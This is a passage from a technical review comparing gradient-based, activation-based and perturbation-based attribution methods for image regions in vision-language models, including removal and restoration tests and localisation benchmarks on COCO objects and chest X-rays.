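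Another correction, EAP-IG, applies integrated gradients to attribution patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that it multiplies the difference in activations by the gradient averaged over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. *Beyond Patching* reports that a gradient at a single point underestimates the effect in flat regions, and the averaging addresses this problem.

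The two corrections follow different paths. Zhang and Wang move only the patched state and leave the rest of the run unchanged, so with enough steps their estimate approaches the effect of the real patch. EAP-IG moves the whole input. In the two-hydrant example, moving only a gives the correct restoring effects of 1 and 0 in the two models, while moving both hydrants gives 0.5 in each. Averaging over the whole input can therefore fix an estimate that is too small because of a flat region, but the result may no longer match the effect of a single patch.

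### From components to image regions

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) compared real patching in image models with gradient estimates, including edge attribution patching and EAP-IG. They removed the object from each photograph, filled the gap with plausible background and looked for the connections that the model needs to recognise the object's class. Their method, Vi-CD, patches one connection at a time and discards it if the class score barely changes. They report that Vi-CD preserves the model's performance with up to ten times fewer connections than earlier methods.

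This favours real patching, but Vi-CD has a second advantage. It tests each connection after discarding earlier ones, so it can keep one of two redundant connections and drop the other. The gradient methods score all connections without accounting for earlier removals. The comparison therefore does not isolate the error of the gradient estimate. The methods also rank connections inside the model, not regions of the image.

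In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) applied attribution patching to image evidence in models that generate text. They created a corrupted run by replacing every image token with an average token, then estimated which attention heads drive internal features for spatial relations, such as "in front of". They calculated the scores once with the clean run's gradient and once with the corrupted run's. The two gradients gave largely consistent lists of top heads. In three detailed examples, the lists shared two, two and one of their top three heads, respectively.

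Disagreement between the two gradients is a useful sign that the model's response is not linear. But the two estimates can agree and both be wrong, because an output can be flat at both ends and steep in between. For a sigmoid whose input goes from −4 to 4, the gradient is 0.018 at each end, so both estimates of the change are 0.14, while the true change is 0.96. Batra and colleagues compared the two estimates with each other, not with real patching, and scored attention heads rather than image tokens.

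None of these studies compared attribution patching with real patching for each image token in a model that generates text. Such a comparison is feasible, since it takes 576 patched runs per photograph at one layer of LLaVA-1.5. A rank correlation between the real and estimated effects would show how far to trust the gradient map.

Attribution patching estimates a region's effect by adding up the estimates for its tokens. Even if each estimate were exact, the sum would be too large when the tokens carry copies of the same evidence. This is a problem because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that visual information spreads across many tokens.

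Patching a whole region takes only one run, so researchers don't need to rely on the sum. They can use the gradient map to choose a few candidate regions and then patch each one as a unit. Patching some low-ranked regions as well would show how often the gradient map misses evidence the model can use.

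## Which family wins when image regions are removed or restored?

A new attribution method usually scores highest in the study that introduces it, partly because its developers can tune it to the tests. The scores of the older methods used as baselines are a better guide for comparing the two families, because the developers have little reason to favour one baseline over another.

### Activation maps with extra knowledge

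Some of the clearest defeats for gradients come from comparisons in which the other side had information that an ordinary attribution map lacks.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used images that contradict common sense. One shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the image, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the image, "moon" fell to 17%, below "sun" at 26%. Over 436 such images, the model gave the common-sense word the higher probability only 27% of the time, so the image usually determined the answer.

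To find the attention heads behind this effect, the researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads at the last position. They selected the 20 heads that most consistently scored words like "sun" above words like "moon", and 20 that did the opposite. Weakening the first group's attention to the image while strengthening the second group's attention to the text raised the share of common-sense answers from 27% to 74%. The same kind of change to 100 random heads had little effect. The selected heads therefore affect the answer, although the intervention's strongest setting multiplied the image attention by −2, which goes well beyond switching it off by multiplying it by 0.

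The attention map marks the image tokens that the first 20 heads attend to most. The gradient map ranks the tokens by the size of the gradient of the logit for "sun", or for the equivalent word for another image. In LLaVA-NeXT, the researchers set the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how often the common-sense word won. Removing 10–30% of the image in the attention map's order raised this rate markedly, and it eventually levelled off at about 80%. Removing tokens in the gradient map's order also raised it substantially, but by less. Removing random tokens barely changed it.

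This result favours attention, but the comparison was uneven. The test measures whether "moon" scores higher than "sun", and the researchers had chosen the heads by how they score these two words against each other. They took the gradient of the "sun" logit alone, so it could highlight a region that raises both logits equally and has no effect on the outcome. Ranking regions by gradient size also ignores sign, so a region that lowers the "sun" logit can rank as high as one that raises it. AttnLRP or gradient-weighted attention might have done better than this plain gradient.

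In 20 randomly chosen images, Ortu and colleagues also outlined the unexpected object, such as the oranges on an operating table. They divided the average map value inside the outline by the average outside it. The table shows the median ratios.

| Model | Selected heads | Gradient | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 4.41 | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.05 | 1.88 | 1.09 |

The ratio measures plausibility. The selected heads have a large lead in Gemma3 but only a small one in LLaVA-NeXT, the model used in the removal test. The ratio also depends on how much a map's values differ. If a map has the value 2 on the object and 1 elsewhere, squaring every value raises the ratio from 2 to 4 without changing the ranking of the patches.

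The selected heads are also specialised. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention from the last position to the image, accuracy on questions about whether an object is present stayed at 87% in LLaVA-NeXT and 84% in Gemma3. A map of what these heads attend to would therefore probably not explain a "Yes" to the question about the hydrant, and other kinds of question may need their own search for heads. However, 13 of the 20 heads in LLaVA-NeXT were also found in a second dataset, which shows objects in the wrong colours, so the heads are not specific to one set of images.

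In 2024, Neo and colleagues compared the effect of replacing the tokens that cover an object with that of replacing the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest. According to Agarwal's summary, replacing the object tokens generally impaired object identification more. Agarwal concludes that gradient-based explanations are ineffective for multimodal models.

The result from Neo and colleagues does not show an advantage for activations, because they chose the object tokens by the object's known location, not with an activation-based map. They also selected images in a way that guaranteed the object mattered. Integrated gradients had to find the important tokens without being given the object's location, and it still clearly beat a random choice of tokens in the similar experiment by Schaumlöffel and colleagues.

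### Gradients against activation strength

Gradient-based attribution won in a study of CLIP, but the study ranked internal features rather than image regions. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) split CLIP's vector for a whole image into features using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few features out of a large set. Up to 64 of 30,000 features were active for each image. They tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on 50 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the text. They tracked the image-text match score as they either set features to zero in order of importance or started with all features at zero and restored them.

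Their own method scores feature j by its activation times the gradient of the match score y:

score(j) = a_j · ∂y/∂a_j

Attribution patching with zero as the corrupted value performed best at both removal and restoration. Activation strength alone did much worse, and at removal it also trailed the integrated gradients baseline.

Activation strength alone represents activation-based methods poorly because it ignores the text. If a photograph shows a hydrant and a dog, it ranks features in the same order for "fire hydrant" and "dog". Multiplying the activation by a logit-lens score corrects this without a backward pass. In the removal test, that product did better than the logit lens alone but worse than the gradient score.

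The mathematics explains the remaining gap. Leaving out scale factors and a small bias term, Dreyer and colleagues show that the gradient score is

a_j · (lens_j − y · s_j)

Here lens_j is the feature's similarity to the text and s_j is its similarity to the whole image vector. Suppose y is 0.3 and two features have equal activations and scale factors. Feature 1 has a lens_j of 0.35 and an s_j of 0.9, so the bracket is 0.35 − 0.27 = 0.08. Feature 2 has a lens_j of 0.30 and an s_j of 0.1, so the bracket is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The logit lens ranks feature 1 higher, and the gradient ranks feature 2 higher. The gradient's ranking is correct for small changes, because CLIP's match score depends only on the direction of the image vector. Feature 1 already points almost the same way as that vector, so a small change in its activation hardly changes the direction.

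The experiment suited the gradient in two ways. It set features to zero, which is exactly the change whose effect the gradient score estimates. There are also few steps between these features and the match score, so a linear estimate has little room for error. There are many more steps between an image patch and a generated word.

### AttnLRP leads at removal, attention often leads at restoration

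*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared the families on image regions in models that generate text. It introduced a method called VTRACE and tested it against seven others, including AttnLRP and attention rollout. The tests used six collections of visual reasoning questions, such as geometry problems, university exam questions and logic puzzles. The methods had to explain the model's whole response, with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and a final answer.

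For the image-only tests, the researchers divided the image tokens into 20 groups by rank. Deletion blurs the corresponding regions group by group, and insertion starts from a fully blurred image and restores them. At each step, the model reprocesses the altered image, and fixed-response scoring takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words in the original response. A two-word response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 · 0.4) = 0.6. The researchers then rescaled each curve so that the fully blurred image scores 0 and the original scores 1.

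The next table shows the areas for Qwen3-VL-8B. Higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion.

| Benchmark | Insertion, AttnLRP | Insertion, rollout | Deletion, AttnLRP | Deletion, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.563 | 0.539 | 0.384 | 0.439 |
| MathVista | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.358 | 0.394 |
| MMMU | 0.612 | 0.627 | 0.419 | 0.444 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.413 | 0.444 |
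| MathVerse | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.360 | 0.384 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.531 | 0.525 | 0.324 | 0.380 |

AttnLRP wins every deletion test, with an average area of 0.376 against the other method's 0.414. In the insertion tests, each method wins three benchmarks, and their averages are almost identical, at 0.585 and 0.584.

Three other models were tested on three of the benchmarks. In Qwen3-VL-4B, AttnLRP again won every deletion test, and it won two of the three insertion tests. In the two InternVL3.5 models, rollout won all six insertion tests, some by a wide margin. On VisualPuzzles with the 8-billion-parameter version, for example, rollout scored 0.622 and AttnLRP 0.540. Rollout also won two of the three deletion tests on that model. Across all four models, AttnLRP won 13 of 15 deletion tests and rollout won 10 of 15 insertion tests.

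The rankings of other baselines also differed between models. HETA, a gradient-based method that adds second derivatives, scored worse than AttnLRP in every image-only test on Qwen3-VL-8B but better at insertion in all six tests on the InternVL3.5 models. IFR, which traces each token's contributions through the forward pass, scored worse than AttnLRP in 10 of 12 tests on Qwen3-VL-8B but better in five of six on InternVL3.5-8B. Results from one model are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method or family for another.

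The winner also depends on the metric. Yuan and colleagues report a second one, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which evaluates the size of the attribution scores as well as their order. If the restored patches hold 50% of the map's total score but recover only 30% of the response's probability, the metric subtracts the difference of 0.2 from the insertion curve at that step. With this penalty, rollout beats AttnLRP at insertion on all six benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-8B, and each method wins on three benchmarks at deletion.

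Two features of the test may have helped rollout. The target is a long response rather than a choice between "Yes" and "No", so a map that ignores the output may be good enough. The test also ranks patches by the absolute size of their scores, and AttnLRP scores, unlike rollout scores, can be negative. Unless the researchers removed the negative values beforehand, a patch with a score of −3 would rank above one with a score of 2, although AttnLRP marks the first as evidence against the response.

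The rescaling also hides how much the image mattered. Recovering half the drop means regaining 0.15 if blurring the whole image lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.50, but only 0.01 if blurring lowers it to 0.78. Long reasoning contains many words that follow from the preceding text, so some of these curves may be based on small differences in score.

Yuan and colleagues found that AttnLRP and rollout ranked in the same order for wrong answers, where users may need an explanation most, as for correct ones. AttnLRP won both the insertion and deletion tests on MMStar and MathVista. On MMMU, rollout won insertion and AttnLRP won deletion.

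A similar division appears when the text describes a photograph. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested six existing methods and their own on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 1,000 images from each of three collections. They removed the highest-ranked 5%, 15% or 30% of pixels, or added them to a blank canvas, and measured the average log-probability of the model's original response. On their scale, a blank image scores 0 and the original scores 100. The table gives averages over the three collections. "Direct contributions" is their own method, and TAM is the Token Activation Map.

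| Method | Deletion, 15% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 15% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 81.1 | 76.3 | 1.3 | 22.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 81.1 | 76.3 | 1.3 | 22.4 |
| Raw attention | 76.4 | 69.6 | −2.9 | 14.1 |
| Attention rollout | 71.8 | 58.9 | −0.5 | 29.6 |
| AttnLRP | 64.2 | 52.0 | 4.8 | 38.6 |
| TAM | 76.6 | 70.0 | 15.6 | 37.7 |
| Direct contributions | 58.6 | 49.6 | 11.8 | 39.2 |

CAM and Grad-CAM have identical results in every column, as they did in the study by Li and colleagues, so the Grad-CAM row provides no separate evidence about gradients. Among the other baselines, AttnLRP is the best at deletion in eight of the nine combinations of collection and pixel share. TAM is the best at insertion in seven, but it is hardly better than raw attention at deletion. When the test restores 30% of the pixels, however, AttnLRP does better than TAM on two of the three collections.

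### Why one map can win one test and lose the other

Redundant evidence could produce this pattern even if two maps highlight the same patches. Suppose a photograph contains two hydrants, one covering patches a1 and a2 and the other covering b1 and b2, and the model answers "Yes" whenever both patches of either hydrant are visible.

| Order on the map | Patches to restore before "Yes" returns | Patches to remove before "Yes" disappears |
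|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | 2 | 3 |
| a1, b1, a2, b2 | 3 | 2 |

Neither order is a better account of what the model used, though each wins one test. The first wins at insertion because restoring regions in that order completes one hydrant before starting on the other. Removing them in the second order damages both hydrants at once, so it wins at deletion.

TAM's smoothing filter tends to group its highest-ranked patches together. AttnLRP has no such filter. If its highest-ranked patches are more scattered, removing them would damage many parts of the image, while restoring them would show only fragments. The results for the smallest share of pixels tested, the top 5%, fit this explanation. Adding AttnLRP's top 5% to a blank canvas made the original response less likely than it was with the blank canvas alone, with scores of −13.5 on one collection and −11.8 on another. TAM scored 4.0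 and −3.7. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested this explanation. A simple check would be to smooth the AttnLRP maps and run both tests again.

The explanation is less convincing for rollout, which does not smooth its maps across the image and was worse than TAM at insertion. Rollout's good insertion results on the InternVL3.5 models may have a different cause. The activation-based CAAP also did well at deletion, so strong deletion scores are not unique to gradient-based methods.

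### Forward-only methods that go beyond attention weights

The new methods in the two studies are activation-based, and both beat AttnLRP in most tests. Unlike raw attention and rollout, they use the value vectors.

Gong and colleagues calculate what each image token adds directly to the logit of a word. Leaving out normalisation, the contribution of image token j is

c(j) = Σ α(j) · (w · v(j)), summed over all heads and layers

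Here α(j) is the attention weight, v(j) is the value vector after the head's output matrix is applied, and w is the word's output weights. The method sets negative contributions to zero. The formula closely resembles gradient-weighted attention, which uses the gradient g in place of w. The two agree if the later layers pass on what attention adds unchanged. Like a gradient, this method takes the chosen word into account, but it needs no backward pass.

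Gong and colleagues' shortcut ignores any image information that reaches the answer through other positions. They cite earlier work that found such indirect contributions minor. But Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that much of the image information in LLaVA models travels through the question tokens, so the shortcut may work less well for questions than for descriptions. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based or perturbation-based maps may be more faithful, but they wanted a map that required little enough computation to use during training. Their map still beat AttnLRP in eight of nine deletion comparisons and seven of nine insertion comparisons.

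VTRACE includes the indirect routes. It first computes a matrix W of direct contributions between positions. For each pair, it measures how far the earlier token's value vector points in the same direction as the total that attention adds at the later position. Before doing so, it subtracts the average value vector of all image tokens, or of all prompt tokens for a text token, so that the score reflects what is distinctive about each one. It sets negative results to zero, averages over the layers and rescales W. It then sums the contributions over paths of every length:

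R = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

Suppose a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to a word in the reasoning, and that word contributes 0.6 to the answer. The indirect path contributes 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3, so the patch's value in R is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. A token's final score also includes contributions that pass through it from earlier tokens.

In one example, a police officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st by the strongest path alone and 2nd by the sum of all paths. Summing the paths also accounts for most of VTRACE's performance. Without it, the insertion area in image-only tests fell from 0.631 to 0.578 and the deletion area rose from 0.327 to 0.362.

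VTRACE beat AttnLRP at both insertion and deletion in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. At about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 gigabytes of memory, compared with 87 for AttnLRP. Some of its lead may come from its weighting of longer paths, which was set to the value that scored best in the researchers' own tests. VTRACE also averages over the layers, so its sum over paths includes some that hidden states cannot follow in a forward pass. For example, information that reaches a word's position at layer 30 cannot leave from that position's state at layer 5. The sum therefore describes only roughly how information moves, and the perturbation tests are the main evidence for the resulting map.

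In the captioning tests, raw attention did worse than a forward-only method that combined attention weights with value vectors and the output weights of the word. This suggests that AttnLRP's advantage over raw attention does not come from its backward pass. Each result comes from the group that developed the winning method, so confirming this would require an independent comparison.

### Searching for the best ranking

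EAGLE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, belongs to neither family because it needs no gradients, attention weights or hidden states. It divides the image into regions and uses the model's output probabilities to search for a good ordering of them.

1. It starts with an empty set S and tries adding each region in turn.
2. For each candidate set, it combines the sufficiency score and the necessity score. For a one-word answer, their sum is p(answer | only S) + 1 − p(answer | everything except S).
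3. It keeps the region that gives the highest total and repeats the process with those that remain.

The order in which the regions enter S becomes the map. In tests by Chen and colleagues, EAGLE beat methods from both families.

This success is partly built in. The insertion area averages p(answer | only S) over the steps, and the deletion area averages p(answer | everything except S). If the test uses the same regions as the search, the average of EAGLE's objective over all steps is therefore

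insertion area + 1 − deletion area

EAGLE is designed to increase this quantity at every step, while AttnLRP and TAM do not use the model's response to altered images. EAGLE's lead shows that rankings can score better on these measures than those from AttnLRP and TAM, but not that EAGLE more accurately describes how the model processes the original photograph.

The search is also slow. Ranking all 64 regions means trying 64 candidates at the first step, 63 at the second and so on, for a total of 2,080. Each candidate requires two runs of the model, one with only the chosen regions and one without them, so a single map takes 4,160 forward passes. AttnLRP takes one forward and one backward pass for a one-word answer. Ranking only the first few regions would take fewer passes but leave the rest of the image unranked.

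The combined objective avoids a weakness of using either score alone. Two hydrants together score highly on the sum whether the model needs both or either one is enough, so EAGLE can find them in both cases. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from the sum, but reporting the two scores separately would let them do so with no extra computation.

A search through thousands of altered images may also find combinations that raise the answer's probability for reasons unrelated to the original photograph. Testing EAGLE's ranking with a kind of change its search did not use, such as replacing the highest-ranked objects with realistic background, would show how much of its lead remains.

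## Do the maps find the right region when it is known?

Removal and restoration tests compare a map with the model's response to altered images. Comparing the map with the region the model used would be more direct, but researchers rarely know that region, so most studies use one that people have marked. One chest X-ray benchmark keeps only the cases where editing the marked region changes the model's answer.

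### Objects that people have outlined

Li and colleagues compared TAM with ten other methods on captions that Qwen2-VL-2B generated for COCO photographs. The table gives some of their object, function-word and combined scores (Obj-IoU, Func-IoU and F1-IoU) in percent. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order gradients.

| Method | Family | Object words | Function words | Combined |
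|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | Activation | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| CAM | Activation | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Grad-CAM | Same maps as CAM | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Gradient | 19.52 | 62.83 | 29.78 |
| AttnLRP | Gradient | 9.92 | 52.41 | 16.69 |
| Raw attention | Activation | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| Attention rollout | Activation | 5.74 | 96.50 | 10.83 |

Activation-based methods have both the highest and the lowest scores in this table, so the differences within that family are larger than those between the two families. Rollout scores 96.5 for function words and 5.7 for objects because its maps are almost blank.

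TAM starts from the CAM map, and its 9-point lead comes entirely from the subtraction and filtering that follow, not from reading activations. Neither step depends on how the original map was made, so Li and colleagues also applied both to other methods. The next table compares the combined scores of CAM and Grad-CAM++ before and after this processing on COCO and two other collections with outlined objects, GranDf and OpenPSG.

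| Map | COCO | GranDf | OpenPSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, raw | 30.1 | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| Grad-CAM++, raw | 29.8 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| CAM, processed (TAM) | 39.1 | 30.8 | 41.0 |
| Grad-CAM++, processed | 33.5 | 30.1 | 36.7 |

The raw maps score nearly the same, with Grad-CAM++ slightly ahead on two of the three collections. After processing, the activation-based map leads on all three, though by less than a point on GranDf. Comparing TAM with raw Grad-CAM++ therefore exaggerates the difference between the families. Li and colleagues developed the two processing steps for CAM maps, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

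TAM's weighting of earlier words adds little to object localisation. When Li and colleagues subtracted a plain average of the earlier words' maps instead of a weighted one, the object score on COCO rose from 27.4 to 27.8, while the function-word score fell from 68.4 to 49.9. The weighting therefore helps by making the maps for function words like "the" blanker.

The methods might also rank differently if only object scores count. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* reports tests in which the gradient-based LLaVA-CAM had a higher object score than TAM on GranDf (21.5 against 18.7) and OpenPSG (27.0 against 26.3), but a lower one on COCO. LLaVA-CAM's combined scores were far lower than TAM's on all three datasets because its maps for function words were much brighter.

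Processing can also help gradient-based maps in models that fill in all the words of an answer in parallel over several rounds instead of writing them one by one. For these models, *Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes Grad-CAM maps from an intermediate layer, applies a rank-based filter, dims the background and subtracts a map of likely interference. The paper reports better localisation than existing methods. Much of this processing resembles TAM's, although the underlying map needs a backward pass.

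### Outlines and the evidence a model uses

All these scores measure plausibility, not whether the model relied on the object. CAM's object score is more than twice that of AttnLRP and nearly four times that of rollout, yet both beat CAM in the deletion tests by Gong and colleagues. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different Qwen models, and Gong and colleagues scored whole responses instead of single words.

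Part of the reversal may come from how the object score treats sparse maps. Computing an IoU requires a cutoff that divides the map into highlighted and unhighlighted cells. Li and colleagues use Otsu's method, which picks the cutoff that best separates bright values from dark ones. If a hydrant covers 20 cells and only 5 cells, all on the hydrant, are bright enough to be highlighted, the IoU is 5/20, or 0.25. Those 5 cells could still be the ones whose removal changes the answer most. A deletion test needs no cutoff because it uses only the ranking of the cells.

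The outline can also be the wrong standard. Li and colleagues show two images in which a model mistook land birds on artificial water backgrounds for waterbirds. They conclude from the TAM maps that the background caused the mistakes. If they are right, a faithful map should highlight the water and overlap poorly with the bird's outline. Replacing the water and running the model again would test their conclusion.

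Sometimes the reference region comes from another model. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) compares TAM maps with outlines from SAM 3, a segmentation model. The comparison leaves out phrases for which SAM 3 found nothing, which were 35% of those naming ordinary objects and 46% of those naming iconographic subjects, such as Jesus Christ. Where the two overlapped, the TAM map was usually a loose blob around a much tighter outline. Such a map may be too coarse for cutting out an object but may still show the evidence accurately, because information about an object can spread to neighbouring image tokens.

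### Chest X-rays with a tested region

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark called MedGround-Bench in which the marked region has passed a causal test. They started with three collections of X-rays, ImaGenome, VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR, in which boxes mark abnormalities. For each abnormality they asked a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart). The abnormality is always present, so the right answer is always "yes". A question enters the benchmark for a particular model only if it passes three checks:

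1. The model answers the question correctly.
2. The answer changes when RadEdit, an image generator for X-rays, redraws the inside of the boxes without the abnormality.
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit redraws everything outside the boxes. RadEdit does this twice, once with an instruction to leave out the abnormality in question and once with an instruction to leave out all abnormalities.

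Suppose a model's answer to the cardiomegaly question is "yes" on the original image, "no" after RadEdit redraws the heart at a normal size, and "yes" after both edits to the rest of the chest. The box around the heart is then the reference region for this model and question. A map that highlights the edge of the film instead misses evidence that the answer depended on.

Xiong and colleagues applied the checks to six models: two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3, and two versions of MedGemma, which was trained on medical data. Each model answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. The benchmark contains 3,940 cases, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with reasoning.

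The second check removes many correct answers that do not depend on the abnormality. Gemma3-4B, for example, directly answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% of the questions passed all three checks. A model that answers "yes" to almost every question would produce this result.

### Eleven methods on the tested regions

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods and their own, MedFocus. They converted each heatmap to boxes by keeping the brightest 10% of its non-zero pixels, grouping pixels that touch, and drawing a box around each group. They measured the IoU between these boxes and the reference boxes. The table gives the results for direct answers, as percentages averaged over the six models.

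| Method | Family | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attention head | Activation | 15.87 | 6.93 | 14.33 |
| Attention rollout | Activation | 2.70 | 0.70 | 2.77 |
| LRP | Gradient | 5.67 | 1.93 | 4.12 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Gradient | 39.24 | 7.73 | 22.73 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient | 34.47 | 8.53 | 20.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Gradient | 30.54 | 7.40 | 18.28 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 11.71 | 9.38 | 13.06 |
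| Asking the model for a box | Neither | 8.24 | 2.45 | 7.55 |
| Asking for a region's name, then outlining it | Neither | 37.62 | 8.33 | 21.76 |
| Occlusion | Neither | 22.16 | 13.62 | 20.56 |
| RISE | Neither | 19.17 | 10.14 | 16.80 |
| MedFocus | Neither | 54.28 | 14.86 | 33.02 |

Occlusion blacks out one small patch at a time, and RISE blacks out a random half of the image each time. The table lists LRP as gradient-based, although Xiong and colleagues group it with the attention-based methods.

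Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, has a higher IoU than the best attention head on all three collections, and its score on ImaGenome is more than twice as high. But most of this lead comes from marking larger areas. On ImaGenome, Grad-CAM covers 81% of the reference region and the attention head covers 19%. The attention head is slightly more precise, though, with 48% of the area it marks inside the reference region, compared with 45% for Grad-CAM.

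The size of the marked area also varies between models. When Xiong and colleagues separately tested Lingshu-7B, another medical model, Grad-CAM covered only 11% of the reference region on ImaGenome, and its IoU of 8.9 was below the attention head's 10.0. Grad-CAM still did better than the attention head on the other two collections.

When responses included step-by-step reasoning, the methods had to explain the probability of the whole response. Many scores fell. For example, Grad-CAM++ dropped from 30.5 to 23.7 on ImaGenome. MedFocus dropped only from 54.3 to 53.0.

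### The cutoff changes the order

Keeping only the brightest 10% of pixels lowers a method's score when the reference region is large. If the region covers 39 of 100 cells and a map ranks all 39 first, the 10 brightest cells give an IoU of only 10/39, or 0.26. Drawing boxes around those 10 cells may add some of the other 29, but how many depends on how the 10 are scattered.

Xiong and colleagues therefore tuned the cutoff for three methods. They used 144 separate PadChest-GR questions to choose the best of 11 cutoffs for each method and model, then repeated the test on the benchmark. The next table shows the results over all direct answers.

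| Method | IoU, fixed cutoff | IoU, tuned cutoff | Precision, tuned | Recall, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attention head | 14.01 | 25.29 | 30.77 | 70.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.24 | 26.40 | 34.54 | 75.53 |
| Occlusion | 20.41 | 25.84 | 37.57 | 67.12 |
| MedFocus, no cutoff needed | 37.93 | 37.93 | 45.37 | 77.68 |

The attention head scores 0.8 points higher than integrated gradients with the fixed cutoff and 1.1 points lower with the tuned one. Changing the cutoff shifts each method's score by 11 to 13 points, so these small differences are weak evidence for either family. Xiong and colleagues did not tune the cutoff for Grad-CAM or gradient-weighted attention, so those methods' scores in the larger table cannot be compared fairly with these tuned scores.

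### Would marking the whole X-ray do as well?

Gradient-weighted attention has the highest IoU of the 11 existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but its other scores suggest that it barely locates anything. Its recall is 99.9% on ImaGenome and 100% on the other two collections. On each collection, its IoU also equals its precision to within 0.01 points. This follows from the definitions. If the marked area P contains the whole reference region R, the area that either covers is simply P, so

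IoU = |R| / |P| = precision

A method that never misses an abnormality, wherever it lies in the chest, is probably marking almost the whole image.

The conversion to boxes may be partly to blame, because a map with sparse but far-reaching bright areas can produce a box that covers the entire image. On a grid of 16 by 16 cells, for example, a diagonal line of 16 bright cells covers only 6% of the image. The cells touch at their corners, so they form one group, and the box around that group spans the whole grid.

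These results make it possible to estimate how well a method would score if it always marked the whole X-ray. Such a box also contains every reference region, and no marked area can be larger. Its IoU therefore cannot exceed that of gradient-weighted attention, apart from a negligible error due to the 99.9% recall on ImaGenome. Weighting the three collections by their numbers of cases gives

(804 · 39.24 + 433 · 7.73 + 643 · 22.73) / 1,880 = 26.3

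Xiong and colleagues do not report this figure, which is a weighted calculation from their published averages. The same weights reproduce their overall score of 37.93 for MedFocus, so the figure is on the same scale as the tuned scores.

A whole-image box would thus score up to 26.3, perhaps somewhat less because gradient-weighted attention may leave out a little of the image. The three tuned methods score 25.3, 26.4 and 25.8, so neither the attention head nor integrated gradients is clearly better than marking the whole image.

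The maps may still contain some information about location. The tuned methods mark less than the whole image, and their precision of 31–38% is higher than the 26.3% maximum for a whole-image box. However, they lose about as much as they gain by missing parts of the reference region. The gain in precision may also come mostly from marking the chest, where abnormalities lie, instead of the corners of the X-ray.

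The overall figure also depends on the mix of collections. ImaGenome supplies 43% of the cases and has the largest reference regions, which favours a method that marks the whole image. If the three collections counted equally, the limit for a whole-image box would fall from 26.3 to 23.2. The tuned scores are available only as overall averages, so they cannot be reweighted this way.

VinDR-CXR is the hardest dataset because its reference regions are small, and a box around the whole image would score at most 7.7. With the fixed cutoff, occlusion (13.6), RISE (10.1) and integrated gradients (9.4) score above this, but the attention head (6.9) does not. But on ImaGenome, the attention head has higher precision and recall than integrated gradients, so the result for small regions does not hold for large ones.

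### MedFocus and its choice of regions

MedFocus divides the X-ray into anatomical regions, blacks them out in turn and uses fixed-response scoring to see which one matters most. It does not use activations or gradients.

1. It takes a normal X-ray on which 11 regions, such as the lungs and the heart, are already marked. It matches the brightness patterns of this image and the new X-ray to transfer the regions, then refines their outlines with MedSAM, a medical segmentation model.
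2. It blacks out the box around each region. It also blacks out four pairs, such as both lungs together.
3. For each altered image, it adds up how much the log-probability of each word in the original response falls, ignoring increases.
4. It marks the region or pair with the largest total. If the response keeps at least 75% of its original probability in every case, MedFocus marks the whole image.

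Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.90 on the original X-ray, 0.30 with the left lung blacked out and 0.80 with the heart blacked out. The scores are ln(0.90/0.30) = 1.10 for the left lung and ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12 for the heart, so MedFocus marks the left lung. Testing the 11 regions and four pairs requires 15 runs on altered images. The method takes 1.65 seconds per case on average, compared with 0.42 for the attention head, 0.53 for Grad-CAM and 7.60 for integrated gradients.

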